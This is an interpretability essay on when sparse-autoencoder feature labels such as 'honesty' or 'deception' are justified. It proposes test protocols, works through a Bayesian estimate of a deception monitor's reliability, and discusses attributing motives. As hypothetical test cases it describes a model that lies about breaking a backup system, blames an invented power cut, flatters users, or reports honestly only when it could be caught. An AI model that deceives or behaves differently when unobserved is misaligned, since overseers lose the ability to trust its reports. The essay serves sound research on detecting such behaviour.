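Interpretability researchers can switch off parts of a model, which psychologists in the 1950s couldn't do with a person. But an intervention supports a particular causal explanation only if certain conditions, known as identification assumptions, hold. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that researchers should state these assumptions. They list four for SAEs: the SAE has recovered the model's true set of features, no feature divides into simpler ones, each feature stands for a single concept, and the dictionary contains every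 feature that matters.

Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A steering result shows what changed when researchers intervened but not, by itself, why. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. "Raising this feature makes Claude flatter people" needs few assumptions. "This feature is why Claude flatters people" also requires the feature to be active during ordinary flattery and to act through the mechanism the model normally uses.

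Lin and Liu searched ten papers, including two of Anthropic's SAE studies, for a section on such assumptions and found none. They also report finding none in a set of 30, but the coders of that set read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. The search of the ten papers is therefore better evidence.

The four assumptions also seem stricter than some labels need. A topic label can be accurate even if another dictionary divides the subject differently, just as a map of postal districts can be correct even though the city could be divided in other ways. The assumptions matter when someone claims that a feature is the unit the model itself uses. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill such sections with stock phrases, and suggest that reviewers check for substance.

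*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage method. Researchers write down in advance what would count as success, extract candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests on different kinds of text, and measure how well the features would work as monitors. The demonstration uses GPT-2 small on a simple grammatical task, continuing sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a key to" with the right name.

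An SAE learned features that were strongly active when a name was the right answer and much less active when it was wrong. Switching off one of these features weakened the model's preference for that name. But when Munigety switched off fifteen of them at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of cases. Features can therefore contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it.

Among ten of these features, the ones that distinguished most sharply between the two roles tended to have less effect when switched off (a correlation of −0.56). With only ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it doesn't establish a general rule. But it gives some reason not to choose features for their selectivity alone.

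When Munigety reworded the sentences to a form like "it was Tom who handed a key to", the features stayed strongly active, but switching one off had less than half its earlier effect. A feature that detects honesty in many settings might likewise influence the model's honesty in only a few, so researchers need to test detection and influence separately.

As monitors, the ten features separated the test cases perfectly. However, the sentences meant to leave a feature inactive didn't contain its name, so a feature that only detected the name would have done equally well. Testing an "honesty" feature on confessions and football reports would have the same weakness.

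### A protocol for "honesty"

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the claim it supports. They treat selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for a label, successful prediction on new passages as moderate evidence, and tests with difficult counterexamples as stronger evidence. The protocol proposed below applies this idea to the four readings of "honesty", combining the standards above with the experiments in earlier sections. Nobody has run all of it on a moral feature.

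| Evidence | What the feature has to do | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New passages | Be active on most passages about honesty and on few others | Topic |
| Inserted words and paraphrases | Stay inactive on a recipe containing "honestly", and stay active when honest statements change wording or language | More than vocabulary |
| Matched stories | Distinguish honest from dishonest characters who say the same words | Portrayal |
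| The model's own reports | Change with the model's honesty and not with the user's | Conduct |
| Other dictionaries and baselines | Recur across seeds and sizes, and do better than random features | A name that doesn't depend on one training run |
| Interventions at normal strengths | Change how often the model reports honestly, with few side effects | A contribution to conduct |

Before starting, researchers should write down their definition of honesty and the scores a feature must reach to pass. They also need to keep some passages out of the search for candidate features. Suppose they compare 16,384 features on 20 pairs of passages, and each feature has an even chance of being more active on the honest passage in each pair. By luck, about 340 features would be more active on the honest passage in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. On 20 new pairs, only about seven of those features would be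 expected to reach 15 again.

The conduct test requires the closest attention to who is speaking. Suppose the model manages a company's computers and its logs show that it broke the backup system. The table shows how active an "honesty" feature should be under each reading.

| Case | Topic | Portrayal | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a false summary of an essay on honesty | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
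| The model writes a thief's confession for a user's novel | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The user admits breaking the backup system | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The model admits breaking the backup system | Inactive | Active | Active |
| The model blames a power cut that it knows never happened | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The two admissions should be worded as similarly as possible. In a further case, the model would give in to pressure and admit to an error that its logs show it didn't make. If the feature were active there too, "apologies by the assistant" would be a better label. The model also has to write these replies itself, because a detector trained on other models' replies may learn only how lying assistants sound.

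As a baseline, researchers could train a probe on the same examples. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. If a probe detects dishonest reports far better than the "honesty" feature does, the feature captures only part of what the model represents about those reports.

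If a feature doesn't recur when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed, a group of features might. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, whether the unit is a neuron, a feature or a subspace. The label should then go to whichever unit recurs across seeds.

Even a good SAE can have badly labelled features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) developed a certificate for whether an SAE preserves a model's predictions in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* They replace the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, measure how the predictions change and calculate an upper limit on the original model's error. The certificate counts as informative if this limit is lower than the error from guessing uniformly among all possible tokens, which is a weak requirement. Bandyopadhyay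 and Ekbal say that the certificate doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual features.

For the interventions, researchers would clamp the feature to values it reaches in ordinary replies and, for comparison, make equally large changes along unrelated directions. They would also measure accuracy, tone and refusals. If lowering the feature made the model both less honest and worse at arithmetic, "attention to detail" might be a better label than "honesty".

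Even a clean result can mislead, and Hu and colleagues give examples from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, which makes this one look more necessary than it is. Silencing can also make a region look less necessary than it is. When researchers silenced one side of a brain area in mice preparing a movement, the other side quickly restored the activity, but it didn't recover in time when they silenced both. If switching off one "honesty" feature has no effect, researchers should try switching off the features most similar to it as well.

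### A deception monitor that is usually wrong

A feature could do well on much of this protocol and still be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a "deception" feature is active on 90% of a model's lies and 2% of its honest replies, and that 0.5% of all replies are lies. The probability that a reply is a lie, given that the feature is active, is

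$$P(\text{lie}\mid\text{active})=\frac{0.90\times 0.005}{0.90\times 0.005+0.02\times 0.995}\approx 0.18$$

In 100,000 replies, the feature would be active on 450 of the 500 lies and on 1,990 of the 99,500 honest replies. About 18% of the replies that activate it would therefore be lies. On a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest replies, that share would be about 98%, so balanced tests can make a label look much more reliable than it is.

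The monitor could still be worth using. Munigety assumes that each error a monitor misses costs $50 and each false alarm costs $0.42. At those prices, and if reviewers recognise every lie they see, the 50 missed lies and 1,990 false alarms would cost about $3,300, compared with $25,000 without a monitor.

### From conduct to motive

A feature that passed the whole protocol would track the model's honest reports and contribute to them, but we still wouldn't know why the model was honest. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers explains what is missing by separating the content of a state from the system's attitude towards that content. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete content, we wouldn't know the attitude. A system that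 believes a certain group is often denied loans is very different from one that has this as its goal.

A model that represents "this user is being flattered" might be describing the conversation, predicting the next reply or aiming to flatter. A model might also flatter without representing flattery. Chalmers notes that sycophancy seems to be more a disposition or character trait than a concept, and that one can be sycophantic without having the concept.

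Chalmers uses a thermostat as a simple case of a system with representations and goals. The thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. As the room warms up, the reading changes but the target stays the same, and the heater runs until they match. A similar test could help identify a goal of pleasing the user. If a feature only represents whether the user is pleased, it should change when the user says thank you. If it represents a goal, it should persist while the user is displeased, and the model should try different approaches until the user is satisfied.

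Tests of motive also need cases in which honesty has a downside for the model, because an honest report without one fits almost any motive. Researchers could arrange for an admission to lower the model's score on a task or to disappoint the user. Cronbach and Meehl describe a related check in which people take a personality test twice, once told to tell the truth and once told to look good to an employer. If the scores change a lot, the test reveals less about how people typically are. Researchers could likewise give a model the same task twice, once with an instruction to be accurate and once with an incentive to impress.

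When testing for sycophancy, it helps to include cases where the flattering answer is true. Suppose a user submits an excellent proof and hopes for praise. Honesty and a wish to please would both lead the model to say "This is excellent", so an active "sycophancy" feature may only be tracking praise. Researchers could put a serious error into the proof and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. If the model points out the error, its earlier praise probably depended on the quality of the proof. If it praises both versions equally, a wish to please becomes more plausible, though the model may just have missed the error. Asking it a neutral question about the proof could help rule that out.

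The most direct test of a motive keeps the honest answer the same and changes only the reasons for giving it. Suppose the model reports that the backup failed. It could have any of three motives, and each would lead it to respond differently to small changes in the situation.

| Change | To avoid being caught | To follow an instruction to report failures | To keep the user from being misled |
|---|---|---|---|
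| The user can no longer check the logs | Stops reporting | Still reports | Still reports |
| Nobody has told the model to report failures | Still reports | Stops reporting | Still reports |
| The user has already seen the failure | Still reports | Still reports | May not mention it |

A real model could have several of these motives at once, and the predictions assume that nothing else encourages it to report. If its behaviour matched the last column, researchers could test whether a feature labelled "concern for the user's understanding" has the role its label implies. If it does, switching it off should stop the report when the user can't check the logs and nobody has asked for one, but should make little difference when a clear instruction gives the model enough reason to report. If switching it off stopped every report, the feature would probably supply something that all reports need,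 such as the words for describing a failure.

### Objections to asking for this much

Some researchers would say that such standards don't address the main use of labels, which is to suggest hypotheses. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are often weaker than simpler methods at detecting or steering a concept specified in advance, but are especially good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, an SAE can suggest which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. On this view, a wrong label wastes only the time spent testing it.

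This is a good argument for letting researchers search with rough labels. Cronbach and Meehl describe how a measure can start crude and improve. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted thermometers more than touch. An "honesty" feature might likewise start with a doubtful label and lead researchers to something better. But the argument doesn't cover a published statement that a model felt guilty, or a conclusion that a model is safe because no "deception" feature was active, because the label is no longer being used as a hypothesis in either case.

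Another objection is that the protocol already provides everything needed to attribute a motive. Chalmers suggests using "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so researchers can discuss a system's goals without first settling whether it is conscious. On this view, if a model's answers change with the reasons as we would expect from concern for the user, it has that concern in the sense that matters for predicting what it will do.

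That seems right, and it is why the tests above concern only behaviour and causes. But it sets a demanding standard. Steering a feature on one prompt is not enough, because the evidence has to cover a range of situations, including new ones where a collection of separate habits would probably fail. The thinner sense of "motive" also leaves out part of the ordinary meaning. A thermostat has a goal, but people don't think it cares about anyone in the room. Report writers who use "guilt" or "care" in the functional sense need to say so, or readers will assume the full ordinary meaning.

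The most serious objection is that a motive may not be located in any single feature. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, the active ones would be in the activations and the standing ones in the weights. An SAE reads only activations, so it could miss a lasting disposition to tell the truth. Even an active motive has specific content, which an SAE may not capture because it is better suited to finding separate concepts than to showing how they combine.

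Chalmers mentions one line of research that might help. Researchers train one probe to recognise names, another to recognise countries and a third to identify which belong together, so that they can read off that Greg lives in Italy. Nobody has shown that this works for goals, and a model's goals are much harder to establish than where Greg lives. But the test that changes the reasons for a report doesn't depend on finding a feature. It could show that a model reports failures to keep users informed even if every feature label were wrong.
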